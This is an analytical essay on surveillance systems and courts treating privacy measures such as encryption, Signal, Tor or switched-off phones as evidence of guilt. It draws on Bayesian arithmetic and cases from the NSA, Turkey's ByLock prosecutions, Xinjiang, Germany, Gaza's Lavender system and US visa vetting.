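A signal can also disappear because harmless people change their behavior. Suppose a popular messaging service turns on encryption for all its users, and 95 percent of threats and 95 percent of everyone else now send encrypted messages. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a person who encrypts is as likely to be a threat as anyone else, 0.01 percent. In a population of one million, a system that flagged encryption would flag 950,000 people.

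This works because using a privacy tool is evidence about people only if they chose to use it. Someone who seeks out an obscure encrypted app has done something most people have not, unlike someone whose phone came with encryption. The evidence also weakens gradually as a tool becomes popular, as the second row of the table shows, because each harmless person who adopts it makes using it slightly weaker evidence against the others.

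Investigators can look for privacy measures beyond the default, such as a second app that few people install. This may restore some of the signal, but the new sign needs its own likelihood ratio. An agency that reuses the old ratio will overstate the strength of its evidence.

### Unraveling

Default encryption protects people who want privacy by hiding them in a crowd. Such a crowd can also shrink as members leave one at a time because each gains by being seen. Economists call this unraveling.

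In *Unraveling Privacy* (2011), the law professor Scott Peppet credits the theory mainly to Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, who worked it out independently in 1981. Peppet explains it with a seller who has a sealed crate of up to 100 oranges and may stay silent about the number but not lie. A seller with 100 oranges will say so, because a buyer would take silence to mean fewer. A seller with 99 then has the same reason to speak, and so on down to the seller with one.

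Suppose five drivers can each choose whether to give a border agency a year of location records, which are free to share and impossible to fake. The records would give Ana a risk score of 10, Ben 20, Carla 30, Dev 40 and Ed 50, where lower is better. The agency gives everyone who declines the average score of the people who decline.

| Drivers still silent | Score for silence | Who gains by disclosing next |
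|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, Carla, Dev, Ed | 30 | Ana, who would get 10 |
| Ben, Carla, Dev, Ed | 35 | Ben, who would get 20 |
| Carla, Dev, Ed | 40 | Carla, who would get 30 |
| Dev, Ed | 45 | Dev, who would get 40 |
| Ed | 50 | Nobody |

Ed can keep his records to himself, but the agency now knows his score anyway. Nobody ordered anyone to disclose, and each driver acted sensibly. But Ana's choice made staying silent worse for the other four, even though she shared only her own data.

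Peppet's examples are mostly commercial, such as car insurers that give discounts to drivers who accept a monitoring device. One example closer to policing is Global Rainmakers, a company that was installing iris scanners across the Mexican city of Leon, first for convicted criminals and then for volunteers. An executive predicted that everyone would join, because "opting out actually puts more of a flag on you".

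Unraveling can stop partway or never start. Peppet describes four obstacles to it:

- **Cost.** If disclosing is as unpleasant to each driver as 12 extra points, Ana and Ben still disclose. Carla would end up with the equivalent of 42, which is worse than the 40 she gets for silence, so she, Dev and Ed stay silent.
- **Missing information.** Some people have no records to share and cannot prove it. An agency then cannot tell whether a silent driver is hiding something, so silence is weaker evidence. People who do have something to hide benefit from this, while people who never owned a smartphone get the same score as them.
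- **A recipient who does not draw the inference.** Many hospitals do not publish ratings of their quality, perhaps because patients assume that their own doctors are above average. Peppet expects insurers to be less trusting, and the same is surely true of border agencies.
- **Norms.** When American colleges made it optional to submit SAT scores, Black and female applicants were more likely than others to withhold reasonably good ones. The researchers suspected that many of them regarded the test as unfair and had come to see withholding as normal.

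Norms matter most for privacy protests. Suppose that Ana has the best score but refuses to disclose on principle. Ben and Carla still gain by disclosing, which leaves Ana, Dev and Ed silent with an average of 33. Dev's score is 40, so he now prefers silence and the unraveling stops. Ana is harmless, but her refusal means she is scored 33 instead of 10. It also makes silence less suspicious for everyone who remains silent, including Ed, which is what defenders of scoring dislike about such protests.

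Peppet doubts that these obstacles will protect privacy for long, because technology keeps making disclosure easier. Giving people control over their data does not solve the problem, since the drivers had full control. A rule against asking for the data also does little, because Ana can volunteer it. The other option is to bar the agency from using the data, or from holding silence against anyone, as Leemann and colleagues try to do with their training method. But then a driver like Ana loses the benefit of a record she would have been happy to show.

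### "Nothing to hide"

The judge Richard Posner noticed early on that unraveling threatened privacy, but thought that little would be lost. Solove quotes his view that people who complain about a lack of privacy mainly want more power to hide facts that others "might use to their disadvantage". Posner compared them to sellers who hide the defects in their products. The popular version of this argument is the British government's slogan for its street cameras, "If you've got nothing to hide, you've got nothing to fear."

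If the slogan means that only wrongdoers hide, it is false in any realistic population. That claim would require an infinite likelihood ratio, and in the worked example 49,995 of the 50,085 people who hide are harmless. These harmless people also have something to fear, because the monitoring flags all of them.

Solove thinks the usual retorts to the "nothing to hide" argument, such as asking to see the other person's credit card bills, are too easy, so he reconstructs a better version. In this version, a security program collects specific and mostly dull facts, such as which numbers people call, and few officials, or perhaps only computers, see them. The harm to a law-abiding person is therefore slight, while preventing an attack is worth a great deal. Posner adds that a computer cannot invade privacy because it is not sentient, and that sifting by machine keeps people from seeing most private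 data.

Solove replies that the "nothing to hide" argument treats privacy as the concealment of bad things and so misses most of the harm. His *Why Privacy Matters Even if You Have 'Nothing to Hide'* (2011) describes several problems that affect people with no guilty secrets. Harmless facts can add up to a revealing one, as when someone buys a book about cancer and then a wig. An agency can use data for a purpose unrelated to the original one, and can keep people from seeing or correcting what it holds about them. Records also leave out people's reasons, so a novelist who buys books about making methamphetamine to research a character looks like a drug manufacturer. A computer may flag someone merely for "an unusual pattern of behavior".

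Posner's point about machines is fairly persuasive for the 949,915 people in the example whom the system does not flag. The point is much weaker for those who are flagged, because their cases go to a person who can act on them. Solove adds that predictions are especially hard to contest, since nobody can easily disprove a claim about something they have not yet done.

His reply shows that harmless people lose something, but it does not prove that they lose more than the public gains. He accepts that an official may admit the harms and argue that the benefits outweigh them. He objects to weighing the whole value of security against one person's privacy, and says officials should ask how much security they would lose by accepting judicial oversight and limits on what they collect. If an agency needed independent evidence before stopping a messenger user, it would miss any of the 90 threats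 for whom it could find none, but it would leave alone all the harmless users whose only suspicious act was installing the app.

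## Encryption as a sign of guilt

Some officials have treated the use of encryption alone as a reason for suspicion. Intelligence agencies have written this into their rules, and prosecutors have argued it in court, where judges have had to explain why they accepted or rejected it.

These cases involve two kinds of evidence that are easy to confuse. Sometimes investigators obtain people's messages and find a plan to commit a crime. Using that plan as evidence doesn't penalize privacy-seeking, since it would be just as incriminating in an unencrypted message. At other times, investigators ask a court to infer wrongdoing from someone's choice of a private app or program. A risk score can count that choice without anybody reading a message.

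### Rules for intelligence agencies

In June 2013, The Guardian published procedures that the US attorney general had approved in 2009 for the NSA's surveillance of foreigners abroad. The program also picked up some messages that Americans had sent to each other inside the United States. Analysts normally had to destroy these when they recognized them, but the agency could keep messages that were "enciphered or reasonably believed to contain secret meaning" for as long as they were useful for codebreaking. In 2014, Congress set a general five-year limit on keeping incidentally collected messages, with an exception for enciphered ones.

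The agency cannot tell whether an encrypted message is harmless until it breaks the encryption, and a stock of old messages may help it break new ones. The rule doesn't assume that people who encrypt are guilty, but Americans who encrypted a message lost a protection they would have kept by writing in plain text.

The same procedures told analysts to presume that a target was not American if they did not know the person's location, unless they had evidence to the contrary. Tor, a free network that relays internet traffic through several computers, hides a user's location. An American whom the agency had already decided to target could therefore lose the protections for Americans by using Tor. The presumption fills a gap in the data with the value that is worse for the person, as the border system does when it enters the maximum for a blank travel history.

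The German broadcasters NDR and WDR reported in July 2014 on rules from XKeyscore, the NSA's system for searching internet traffic. The rules tagged people who connected to the servers that list Tor's relays, including one that a student ran in Germany. They also tagged people who visited the Tor Project's website from outside the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and people who searched for Tails, an operating system designed to leave no trace on a computer. A comment in the code described Tails as "advocated by extremists on extremist forums".

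Extremists may well have recommended Tails, but journalists and privacy groups did too, and the rules tagged anyone who looked it up. The excerpt the broadcasters published doesn't show how long the agency kept the tags or whether any analyst acted on them. An agency could reasonably want to know who uses Tor to study the network, and a tag made for that purpose is much less serious than one that leads an officer to visit someone's home.

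### A program on a computer

In *State v. Levie* (2005), the Minnesota Court of Appeals had to decide whether a trial court could admit evidence that a defendant had encryption software. Ari Levie was appealing his convictions for sexual offenses involving a nine-year-old girl. Police had found PGP, a widely used encryption program, on his computer. The court held that the program was "at least somewhat relevant" to the case against him.

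Most of the evidence did not involve encryption. The girl testified against him, and his browser history included searches for "Lolita". The ruling does not mention any encrypted files, so the inference came entirely from his having the program. The police witness acknowledged that PGP might come with every new Macintosh computer. If so, having it showed little more than which computer Levie had bought, and its likelihood ratio as evidence of guilt would be close to 1.

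The low bar for relevance in American courts partly explains the result. Evidence is relevant if it makes a fact even slightly more or less likely, though judges then have to consider whether it would unfairly prejudice the defendant. The court held only that the trial court had not made a serious error by hearing about the encryption, in a case where other evidence was much more important. Some retellings wrongly suggest that it took encryption as proof of crime. Prosecutors can still cite the ruling when they want to mention a defendant's privacy tools.

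### The "8 December" case

French police arrested a group of far-left activists on December 8, 2020, and prosecutors charged seven people with terrorist conspiracy. La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group that examined the case file, reported in 2023 that the domestic intelligence service had described the whole group as behaving clandestinely, citing their use of encrypted apps, Tor and Tails. Investigators also asked the defendants why they used such tools.

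The case also included evidence beyond the defendants' choice of tools. Police had recorded conversations in which some defendants talked about violence against the state. Some defendants had experimented with homemade explosives, and some had guns. The main defendant had fought alongside Kurdish forces in Syria. The defendants said the explosives were a pastime and the talk was bravado. Prosecutors did not identify a target or a date for an attack.

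French law punishes people who join a group that is preparing acts of terrorism, even if the preparations are at an early stage and the group has not chosen a target. Prosecutors need evidence that the group had a serious purpose, and secrecy is especially useful to them because people who are merely experimenting with explosives would seem to have less to hide. But secrecy is weak evidence against political activists, many of whom expect the police to watch them whatever they are doing.

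In December 2023 the Paris criminal court convicted all seven. The heaviest sentence was five years in prison, half of it suspended. It is hard to know how much the encryption contributed to the verdict, since the recordings and explosives would have been serious evidence without it.

### ByLock

Turkey has gone much further than either of these courts. ByLock was an encrypted messaging app once available in Google's and Apple's app stores. Turkish authorities concluded that it was used by followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen, whose movement they blame for the attempted coup of July 2016. Turkey's intelligence agency obtained data from the app's server, and prosecutors used it to identify around 100,000 people as users. Turkish courts convicted many of them of belonging to an armed terrorist organization.

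Turkey's highest court for criminal appeals held that it was enough for prosecutors to show, without the content of the messages, that a person had joined the network on the organization's instructions and used it to communicate in secret. The courts generally treated using the app as proof of both.

Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher from Kayseri, was among those convicted and was sentenced to six years and three months. The decisive evidence was his use of ByLock. As corroboration, the courts cited his account at a bank linked to the movement and his membership of a trade union and an association, although all three organisations were legal at the time.

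He took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, whose Grand Chamber ruled in his favor in September 2023. The Court accepted that ByLock was not an ordinary commercial app and that using it could suggest some connection with Gülen's movement. But it objected that the Turkish courts had also treated use of the app as proof of membership of an armed organization, which under Turkish law requires that the person knew of the organization's violent aims and chose to join it. This made it almost impossible for a defendant to show that he was innocent. By eleven votes to six, the judges found a violation of Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which forbids punishment without law, because the Turkish courts had in effect created an offense of using ByLock.

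The six dissenters on that point thought the problem was how the Turkish courts had weighed the evidence, which falls under the right to a fair trial. The Court also found a violation of that right, by a much larger majority. The Turkish courts had not given Yalçınkaya the raw data from the server, so he could not have an expert check it, and they had not answered his arguments about its reliability.

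Those arguments had a factual basis. In December 2017, Turkish prosecutors had announced that 11,480 people on their lists had never knowingly used ByLock. Other apps had connected their phones to its server. Nobody could have discovered this error by asking how common ByLock was among Gülen's followers, because it was in the data that identified the users.

The ruling has changed little in Turkey. The justice minister, Yılmaz Tunç, called it unacceptable. A court in Kayseri retried Yalçınkaya in September 2024, convicted him again and imposed the same sentence. In July 2025, the European Court found similar violations in the cases of 239 more people.

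### Prairieland

On the night of July 4, 2025, protesters set off fireworks and vandalized vehicles outside the Prairieland Detention Center in Alvarado, Texas, which holds people for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). When a police officer arrived, one of the protesters, Benjamin Song, shot and wounded him with a rifle. In March 2026, a federal jury convicted eight people of rioting, providing material support to terrorists and explosives offenses, and a ninth of concealing documents. The government called them an "antifa cell", after the loose anti-fascist movement.

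Prosecutors had messages from the group's chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. According to the Justice Department's *Antifa Cell Members Convicted in Prairieland ICE Detention Center Shooting* (2026), some defendants had scouted the site and discussed bringing firearms, medical kits and fireworks. FOX 4's *Alvarado ICE facility ambush trial* adds that they allegedly discussed cameras and exit routes. This is ordinary evidence drawn from the content of messages. Prosecutors also had eleven guns and body armor from the scene, fingerprints, and the testimony of members who had pleaded guilty. One of them said Song had proposed freeing the detainees and told the group to bring rifles.

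Prosecutors also used the choice of Signal against the defendants. They stressed that the app had an auto-delete function, that members used false names in the chats and that participants had switched off their phones or blocked the signal. Their expert on antifa, Kyle Shideler of the Center for Security Policy, a conservative think tank, described using Signal as a common antifa tactic. The Intercept (2026) reported that he also told the court he used Signal himself. In his closing argument, the prosecutor Shawn Smith said that using Signal and wearing black clothing were "tactics that assisted in the ambush of a cop".

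Unlike the inference in *Levie*, Smith's argument treated Signal as a means of carrying out the crime, much as a prosecutor might treat a getaway car. Owning a car isn't suspicious, but a car can be used in a robbery. The argument is sound if other evidence proves that there was an ambush and that the defendant intended to help with it. Without that evidence, the same reasoning would make anyone who used the same app as Song an accomplice.

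Shideler's own testimony suggests that the precautions proved little about intent. He told the jury that the group's conduct was "consistent with a noise demonstration up until the rifles", according to KERA News' *Both sides rest in Prairieland trial after prosecution's final witnesses* (2026). The defense said that most of the group had planned only a noise demonstration, with fireworks to cheer the detainees. People might have used Signal and worn black for either a noise demonstration or an ambush, so the evidence that could distinguish the two was the rifles and the messages about them.

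Juries don't explain their verdicts, so it is unclear how much weight the jurors gave to the app. They convicted only Song of attempted murder, although three others had faced the same charge, so they may have distinguished between taking part in the group's secrecy and sharing his intention to shoot. The Appeal's *Trump’s Crackdown on Dissent Comes for Minnesota Anti-ICE Organizers* reported that prosecutors used Signal and the black clothing to prove membership of the cell. This describes the prosecutors' argument accurately but leaves out the guns, the messages and the cooperating witnesses.

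A warrant affidavit for another defendant contains a far cruder version of the inference. A Johnson County detective wrote that he knew, from training and experience, that people who use end-to-end encrypted chats are engaged in criminal activity, such as conspiracy and the sharing of child sexual abuse material. Taken literally, his claim would mean that the government's own expert and everyone whose phone encrypts messages by default are criminals. Such claims may have the most influence in warrant applications, because most applications never receive a public hearing and the judge hears only from the police.

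The ninth defendant, Daniel Sanchez Estrada, was not at the protest, and his crime was hiding material. After his wife, Maricela Rueda, was arrested, he moved a box of political pamphlets to another location. Smith told the jury that the group cared about "hiding their material". Sanchez Estrada's lawyer replied that the box held his client's own belongings, and that a government agent had testified that investigators used none of it. *Prairieland Defendant Sentenced to 30 Years in Prison* (Sledge, 2026) reported Sanchez Estrada's sentence. The nine defendants received sentences of 30, 50, 70 or 100 years, according to *Transcript of the Federal Trial & Sentencing* (Support the Prairieland Defendants, 2026). At least four of them, including Sanchez Estrada, are appealing, according to *At least 4 Prairieland ICE shooting defendants to appeal convictions* (Osibamowo, 2026).

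### The Minnesota Signal chats

In June 2026, federal prosecutors in Minneapolis charged 15 people with conspiring to impede or injure federal officers during the previous winter's immigration crackdown, Operation Metro Surge. They allege the defendants belonged to or worked with a group called Direct Action Minnesota, which blockaded a federal building and followed agents' cars. The acts alleged in the Justice Department's *15 Members of Direct Action Minnesota* include ramming one agent's vehicle and kicking another. No jury has heard the case yet.

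Nearly all the Signal evidence in this case is the content of messages. Sahan Journal found that the vast majority of the 96-page indictment quotes from Signal chats, and *How Did the Feds Get Into Anti-ICE Activists' Signal Messages?* (Mazurov, 2026) counts more than 100 messages from more than a dozen groups. In one message, a defendant reports an immigration raid, gives the license plate of a government vehicle and asks people to go there. Prosecutors say another defendant then went to the scene, knocked an agent's notes out of his hand and dented the vehicle.

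Reading a message does not settle whether its sender had criminal intent. The indictment quotes a professor who used Signal to ask people with union connections to press for protests at the federal building instead of downtown. That is ordinary political organizing unless other evidence shows he meant to bring about a crime.

The choice of app also appears among the allegations. The Justice Department wrote that members "almost exclusively" used Signal, practiced "operational security" and collected phones before meetings to prevent recordings. Ruddock, an advocate at the digital rights group Free Press, objects in the opinion article *Trump's Crackdown on Dissent is Targeting Signal—and Zines* (2026) that the government is presenting standard precautions as core elements of a conspiracy. Prosecutors could answer that they are only describing how the group was organized, as they would in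 any conspiracy case. The trial should show which description is fairer. If prosecutors ask jurors to conclude that the defendants collected phones because they were planning crimes, they will be using the precaution itself as evidence of guilt, and the defense can point out that agents really were trying to record them.

Reason reported that undercover agents had attended activists' meetings in churches, libraries and union halls and had gained access to Signal chats. It is not clear how the agents obtained all of the messages, but Mazurov found clues in the indictment that they may have had some defendants' phones. Encryption did not stop the government from obtaining messages, which weakens the argument that officials must rely on people's choice of app because they cannot see anything else.

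The defense has asked the judge to make the government disclose far more about this surveillance. In November, three churches filed a brief in support, as MPR News' *Twin Cities churches go to court seeking full details of federal surveillance* (2026) reported.

### Phones sold to criminals

The strongest argument for treating encryption as a sign of guilt comes from companies that sold secure phones largely to criminals. EncroChat sold modified handsets that sent encrypted messages and could be wiped in an emergency. A six-month subscription cost around €1,500. French and Dutch police broke into the network in the spring of 2020 and read messages as people sent them. The UK's National Crime Agency said that EncroChat had 60,000 users worldwide, about 10,000 of them in Britain, and that its sole use was planning and coordinating crime. Police forces across Europe made thousands of arrests.

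Sky ECC was a similar but larger service. Europol estimated that it had about 170,000 users in March 2021, when Belgian, Dutch and French police announced that they had been reading its messages. The same month, the United States indicted the chief executive of the company behind it, who denied that he had built the service for criminals.

The arithmetic for EncroChat is very different from that for an ordinary messenger. Suppose that Britain has 50 million adults, of whom 100,000 are serious criminals, and that 9,000 of the 10,000 EncroChat users were among them. Then 9 percent of the criminals had an EncroChat phone, compared with about 0.002 percent of everyone else, a likelihood ratio of about 4,500. Learning that someone has the phone raises the probability that they are a serious criminal from 0.2 percent to 90 percent, which surely justifies an investigation.

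The ratio is so high because the phones were expensive and obscure, not because they were encrypted. A journalist or an abused spouse could have sent encrypted messages for free.

Even this example does not fully support scoring. Police could estimate that most users were criminals only after reading their messages. Before that, they knew only that EncroChat phones kept turning up in criminal investigations. The inference that an owner was probably a criminal helped to justify breaking into the network, but prosecutors built their cases mainly on the messages and on evidence of who had sent them. If one user in ten was harmless, convicting every owner would have meant a thousand wrongful convictions in Britain alone.

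### Applying the same test to Signal

Tens of millions of people use Signal, a free encrypted messaging app. In December 2024, after Chinese hackers had broken into American phone companies, the US government's cybersecurity agency advised senior officials and politicians to use an end-to-end encrypted messaging app such as Signal. In Minneapolis, a large network of group chats, mostly on Signal, formed during the immigration operation. Many residents learned from these chats that federal agents had shot Alex Pretti, an intensive care nurse, in January 2026. Reason reported that one of those residents was a law professor.

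Courts also need to compare violent activists' use of Signal with that of other activists, rather than that of the average American. A prosecutor may point out that violent activists use Signal far more than the average American, which is probably true. But a jury in a protest case already knows that the defendant is an activist, and has to decide whether this activist planned violence.

Suppose that 100 people attend protests outside a detention center and that 10 of them are planning violence. All 10 use Signal, and so do 81 of the other 90. The likelihood ratio is about 1.1, so learning that a protester uses Signal raises the probability that they are planning violence from 10 percent to 11 percent. A message from a protester telling others to bring rifles would be far stronger evidence than their use of Signal.

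ByLock falls between EncroChat and Signal. Perhaps few people outside Gülen's movement used it, in which case using it was good evidence of a link to the movement. But the movement also ran schools and businesses and had a great many followers, most of whom may have known nothing about a coup. The Turkish courts treated strong evidence that a person was connected to the movement as equally strong evidence that the person had knowingly joined an armed organization. The likelihood ratio for knowingly joining could be low even if the ratio for a connection was in the thousands.

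Context can make the use of an ordinary privacy tool suspicious. If a group that otherwise talks openly switches to disappearing messages the day before a robbery, the change is informative because it is unusual for them and the timing fits. Investigators could check the group's earlier habits to see whether the switch was unusual. The claim that using Signal is suspicious in itself would be much harder to test, and the figures for its use suggest it is false.

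### The locked vault

The most direct judicial statement against the inference comes from the US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, in a 2012 case about a man it called John Doe. Investigators looking for child sexual abuse images had seized his laptops and external hard drives, parts of which were encrypted. A grand jury ordered him to decrypt them, and the district court jailed him for contempt when he refused.

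The government argued, in part, that the encryption showed Doe was trying to hide something. The appeals court was not persuaded, and compared the drives to a vault, which is "capable of storing mountains of incriminating documents" but may hold nothing. The government's forensic examiner had admitted that he could not tell whether the encrypted space held any files, because the program fills empty space with random characters that look the same as data. The court ruled that decrypting the drives would amount to testimony and that the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination covered Doe's refusal.

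The court made this statement while deciding whether the government already knew that particular files existed, which the government would have needed to show to compel him. It was not deciding whether a jury may ever hear about a defendant's encryption, so the statement does not contradict *Levie*. As a federal ruling from another region, the decision also would not bind Minnesota's courts.

Most people don't own a vault, so a burglar might reasonably guess that a house with one holds valuables. The court reasoned that this guess would not establish what was inside, and that encryption is far more common than vaults.

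The investigators also had a much better reason to suspect Doe. They believed an online account was sharing illegal images, traced it to internet connections at several hotels, and compared the guest lists. Only Doe had stayed at all of the hotels on the relevant dates.

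## Having no phone, or switching it off

Device abstention means not owning or carrying a device that would produce data, or switching it off. Investigators in the Doe case could seize encrypted drives, but people who leave their phones at home or have never owned one leave nothing to seize. A system can count that against them too.

### How a gap becomes a record

A system can detect missing data only if it expects data. A phone regularly contacts nearby masts while it is on, so the network operator knows when it last did so. Anyone with the operator's records can list the phones that stopped making contact at two in the morning, which is how SKYNET's analysts could look for phones that were often switched off. An agency needs a register of residents to compare with its phone data if it wants to identify those without smartphones, but it can identify travelers without social media accounts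 just by asking about accounts on a form.

A gap in someone's phone data is harder to clear up than an encrypted message. If investigators eventually get into the phone, they may find that the messages were harmless, but when two people go for a walk without their phones, there is usually no record of the conversation to check.

### The Xinjiang police app

Since late 2016, the Chinese government has held up to a million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in "political education" camps in the northwestern region of Xinjiang. One of its main surveillance systems there is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which combines data from cameras, checkpoints and other sources. It flags people to police and other officials through a phone app, which the officials also use to report back.

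Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the app in early 2018 and hired Cure53, a security company in Berlin, to reverse engineer it. *China's Algorithms of Repression*, published by Human Rights Watch in May 2019, describes what they found. The researchers had no username or password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so they saw the forms and menus but no real people's data. Some pages would not load, so they worked out what those were for from the source code. Someone familiar with the app recognized their screenshots.

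On one page, officials record whether a person belongs to any of 36 types marked for special attention. According to Human Rights Watch's press release, the types include people who have stopped using smartphones, people who do not socialize with their neighbors and people who collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm". The authorities also treated "often avoiding using the front door" as suspicious. Officials choose the type from a menu, so this part of the system depends on somebody noticing that a neighbor has stopped using a smartphone.

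Other flags came from the platform itself, which sent officers "investigative missions" when something in the data looked wrong.

| What the platform noticed | Explanations the officer could choose |
|---|---|
| It had lost track of a phone | A menu of reasons why the phone went "off-grid" |
| It had lost track of a vehicle | Out of Xinjiang, unused, being repaired, lent or sold |
| It had lost track of an ID card | Away for work or school, in hospital, abroad, in criminal detention, in political education, whereabouts unclear |
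| Unusual electricity use | New appliances, renovation, farming, tools with no reasonable domestic use, no explanation |

The officer then recorded whether the person seemed suspicious and whether the police should investigate further. The menus show that the designers expected many innocent explanations. One choice for a missing ID card was that the state had already put its owner in a camp.

Much of the platform seemed to run on simple rules, such as investigating anyone who drives a car registered to someone else. Human Rights Watch could not tell whether the central system also used more sophisticated methods. The app also does not show how often each flag was raised or how many flagged people the authorities detained.

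An official in the region told Human Rights Watch (2020) that when the system lost track of a villager, officers would go to his home and ask whether he had been working in the fields and had not gone anywhere. As long as he said yes, they reported that everything was fine. They had too many of these tasks to do them properly, and in this case their carelessness probably protected people.

A woman whom Human Rights Watch calls Aylin said that an official phoned her mother and asked how long she had been using her number. Her mother said eleven years, and the police told her she was lying and it was seven. She was frightened and accidentally hung up, then got a new SIM card using her son's ID. Two days later, the authorities detained mother and son for buying the card and using it to call Aylin.

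Keeping a smartphone was also dangerous. The app listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and several people told Human Rights Watch that the police had detained them or their relatives after finding such software. One former resident said people did not know which apps or websites counted as unlawful. Even people with nothing criminal to hide had good reason to give up their phones, so doing so was poor evidence of a threat.

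### The Aksu list

The app alone does not prove that the authorities locked anyone up for switching off a phone, but there is better evidence in a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang. Radio Free Asia gave the spreadsheet, which dates from late 2018, to Human Rights Watch. It gives a reason for each detention, usually in a sentence or two. Human Rights Watch found that the reasons included going "off grid", for example by "switching off their phone repeatedly". They also included having no fixed address and using a phone number registered to someone else. One person was detained after losing an ID card that somebody else then used.

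The list is probably genuine. Uyghurs abroad identified 18 people on it as immediate relatives, and when the researchers called a foreign number on the list, a detainee's sister answered. Two experts on Xinjiang also judged it authentic. Rappler reported that Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian accused Human Rights Watch of "stirring up trouble" and called the report "not worth refuting".

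The recorded reasons may not always be the real ones. The official who described the village visits also said that localities had arrest quotas, which officers filled by arresting people at random and accusing them of extremism. In some cases, a switched-off phone may have been an excuse that officers wrote down afterwards. Human Rights Watch did not report how many entries mention phones. The Chinese government says its campaign is a response to terrorism, and attackers bombed a market in the regional capital, Urumqi, in 2014. But the list gives terrorism or extremism as the reason for only about 10 percent of the detentions, and the authorities did not accuse even those people of violence.

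### Andrej Holm

Investigators in a democracy have made the same inference. In August 2007, German police arrested Andrej Holm, a sociologist in Berlin, on suspicion of belonging to the *militante gruppe*, a far-left group. The group had claimed more than two dozen arson attacks, according to DW's *Controversial Arrest Quashed* (2007). Investigators had already been watching Holm for ten months, according to the civil liberties group Humanistische Union. Police arrested three other people at about the same time for trying to set fire to army trucks.

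Humanistische Union's *Wer sein Privatleben schützen will, ist verdächtig* ("Anyone who wants to protect their private life is suspect", 2008) reports that prosecutors held it against Holm and the other suspects that they had gone to certain meetings and walks without their phones, or with them switched off. The prosecutors called this typical of how the far left conspires. Investigators had sent the suspects' phones hourly "silent" text messages, which the owner does not see, to find out where each phone was and whether it was on.

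Humanistische Union complained that investigators found nothing to confirm their theory and then attributed this to the suspects' skill at conspiracy. If they did, their reasoning was invalid. Suppose investigators think a man is 50 percent likely to be guilty, and that they would have a 50 percent chance of overhearing him plotting if he were guilty and no chance if he were innocent. If they listen for months and hear nothing, the probability of guilt should fall to 33 percent. If they think a guilty man would be careful enough to have only a 10 percent chance of being overheard, it should fall to 47 percent. Assuming the suspects are careful weakens silence as evidence of innocence, but cannot make it evidence of guilt.

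Holm was released on bail after three weeks, and the prosecutors appealed to the Federal Court of Justice (BGH). In *StB 34/07* (2007), the judges rejected the appeal and canceled the arrest warrant. They focused on an email account that Holm had shared with another suspect, in which the two men left each other coded messages. The judges accepted that Holm apparently wanted to keep these contacts secret. But nobody had worked out what the code words meant or what the men had discussed when they met, so the secrecy did not show that Holm belonged to the group. Holm also evidently knew the authorities were watching him, which gave him a general reason to hide his far-left activities, such as his work on an underground magazine.

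The judges did not mention the phones, but their reasoning applies to them too, because leaving a phone at home also suggests that someone wants privacy without showing why. The ruling did not make secrecy irrelevant, though. The judges thought the evidence as a whole amounted to an initial suspicion that Holm was a member, which in German law can justify an investigation but not jail. In another suspect's case, the BGH did find a strong suspicion of membership.

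In a later case about the same group, the BGH held that fitting a profile of a group's supposed traits is generally not reliable evidence about a suspect if most of the criteria are general enough to fit a considerable number of people.

### Lavender

Changing phones leaves a gap too, because the old number goes silent and the new one has no history. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (April 2024) reported that the Israeli military was using a system of that name to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants whom it could bomb. The article's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, according to Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024).

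Lavender scores residents on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Human Rights Watch (2024) believes that it learns from the records of suspected militants, much as SKYNET's model learned from those of couriers. The organization bases this on a 2023 presentation in which an Israeli officer described such a tool.

The evidence that Lavender counts changes of phone is weaker. It comes from a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. Sariel described a "target machine" much like Lavender, and the traits that could raise a person's rating included repeatedly changing phones or addresses. The book is good evidence that a senior officer thought the trait worth counting, but it does not establish that Lavender uses it, and Human Rights Watch had no access to the system.

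Changing phones repeatedly would be a particularly poor indicator of militancy in Gaza during the war. On October 13, 2023, Israel ordered everyone in the north, more than a million people, to leave within 24 hours. It had also cut the power lines, so many people could not charge their phones. Suppose that 2 percent of adults are militants, and that before the war 40 percent of militants and 4 percent of other people changed phones repeatedly. Someone who did so would have a 17 percent chance of being a militant. If the war raises these rates to 60 percent and 40 percent, the chance falls to 3 percent. A model trained on prewar records would keep applying the old rates until somebody retrained it.

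How carefully officers checked the results therefore matters a great deal. In an extract published by Longreads (2024), one source said that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that the target was a man. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) noted that +972 put the error rate at 10 percent, and that the errors included people who had inherited a phone number. +972 also reported that the system had marked tens of thousands of people, so a 10 percent error rate would mean thousands of mistakes.

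The military disputes this account. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one, described the system as a "database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", and said that analysts make the decisions. Outsiders cannot check either account without access to the system.

### Visa applicants with private accounts

The United States has put a similar inference into written instructions. On May 30, 2025, the State Department sent all its embassies and consulates a cable about people applying for temporary visas to visit Harvard University, whether as students, speakers or tourists. The cable, *Enhanced vetting for All Nonimmigrant Visa Applicants Traveling to Harvard University* (2025), told officers to review each applicant's entire online presence and consider whether "the lack of any online presence", or accounts that were private or hard to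 see, "may be reflective of evasiveness and call into question the applicant's credibility". Officers also had to ask applicants to make their accounts public and warn them that hidden accounts "could be construed as an effort to evade or hide certain activity".

The department presented this as its usual approach to applicants who do not provide requested information. That description fits people with private accounts reasonably well, but someone with no accounts has withheld nothing and has no way to prove it.

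Applicants learn of the request and can respond to it, unlike a driver photographed by a roadside camera. But the visa process gives them little protection if the officer remains suspicious. The cable told officers to refuse anyone who did not credibly meet the visa's requirements to the officer's "personal satisfaction".

The Harvard rule was a pilot. A cable of June 18, 2025 extended the review to student and exchange visas. Loren Locke, a former consular officer, warns applicants in Locke Immigration's *State Dept. Cable Reveals New Visa Vetting Policy* that deleting their accounts could also count against them. She thinks a meaningful review would take at least ten minutes per person, and students and exchange visitors received more than 700,000 visas in the 2024 fiscal year.

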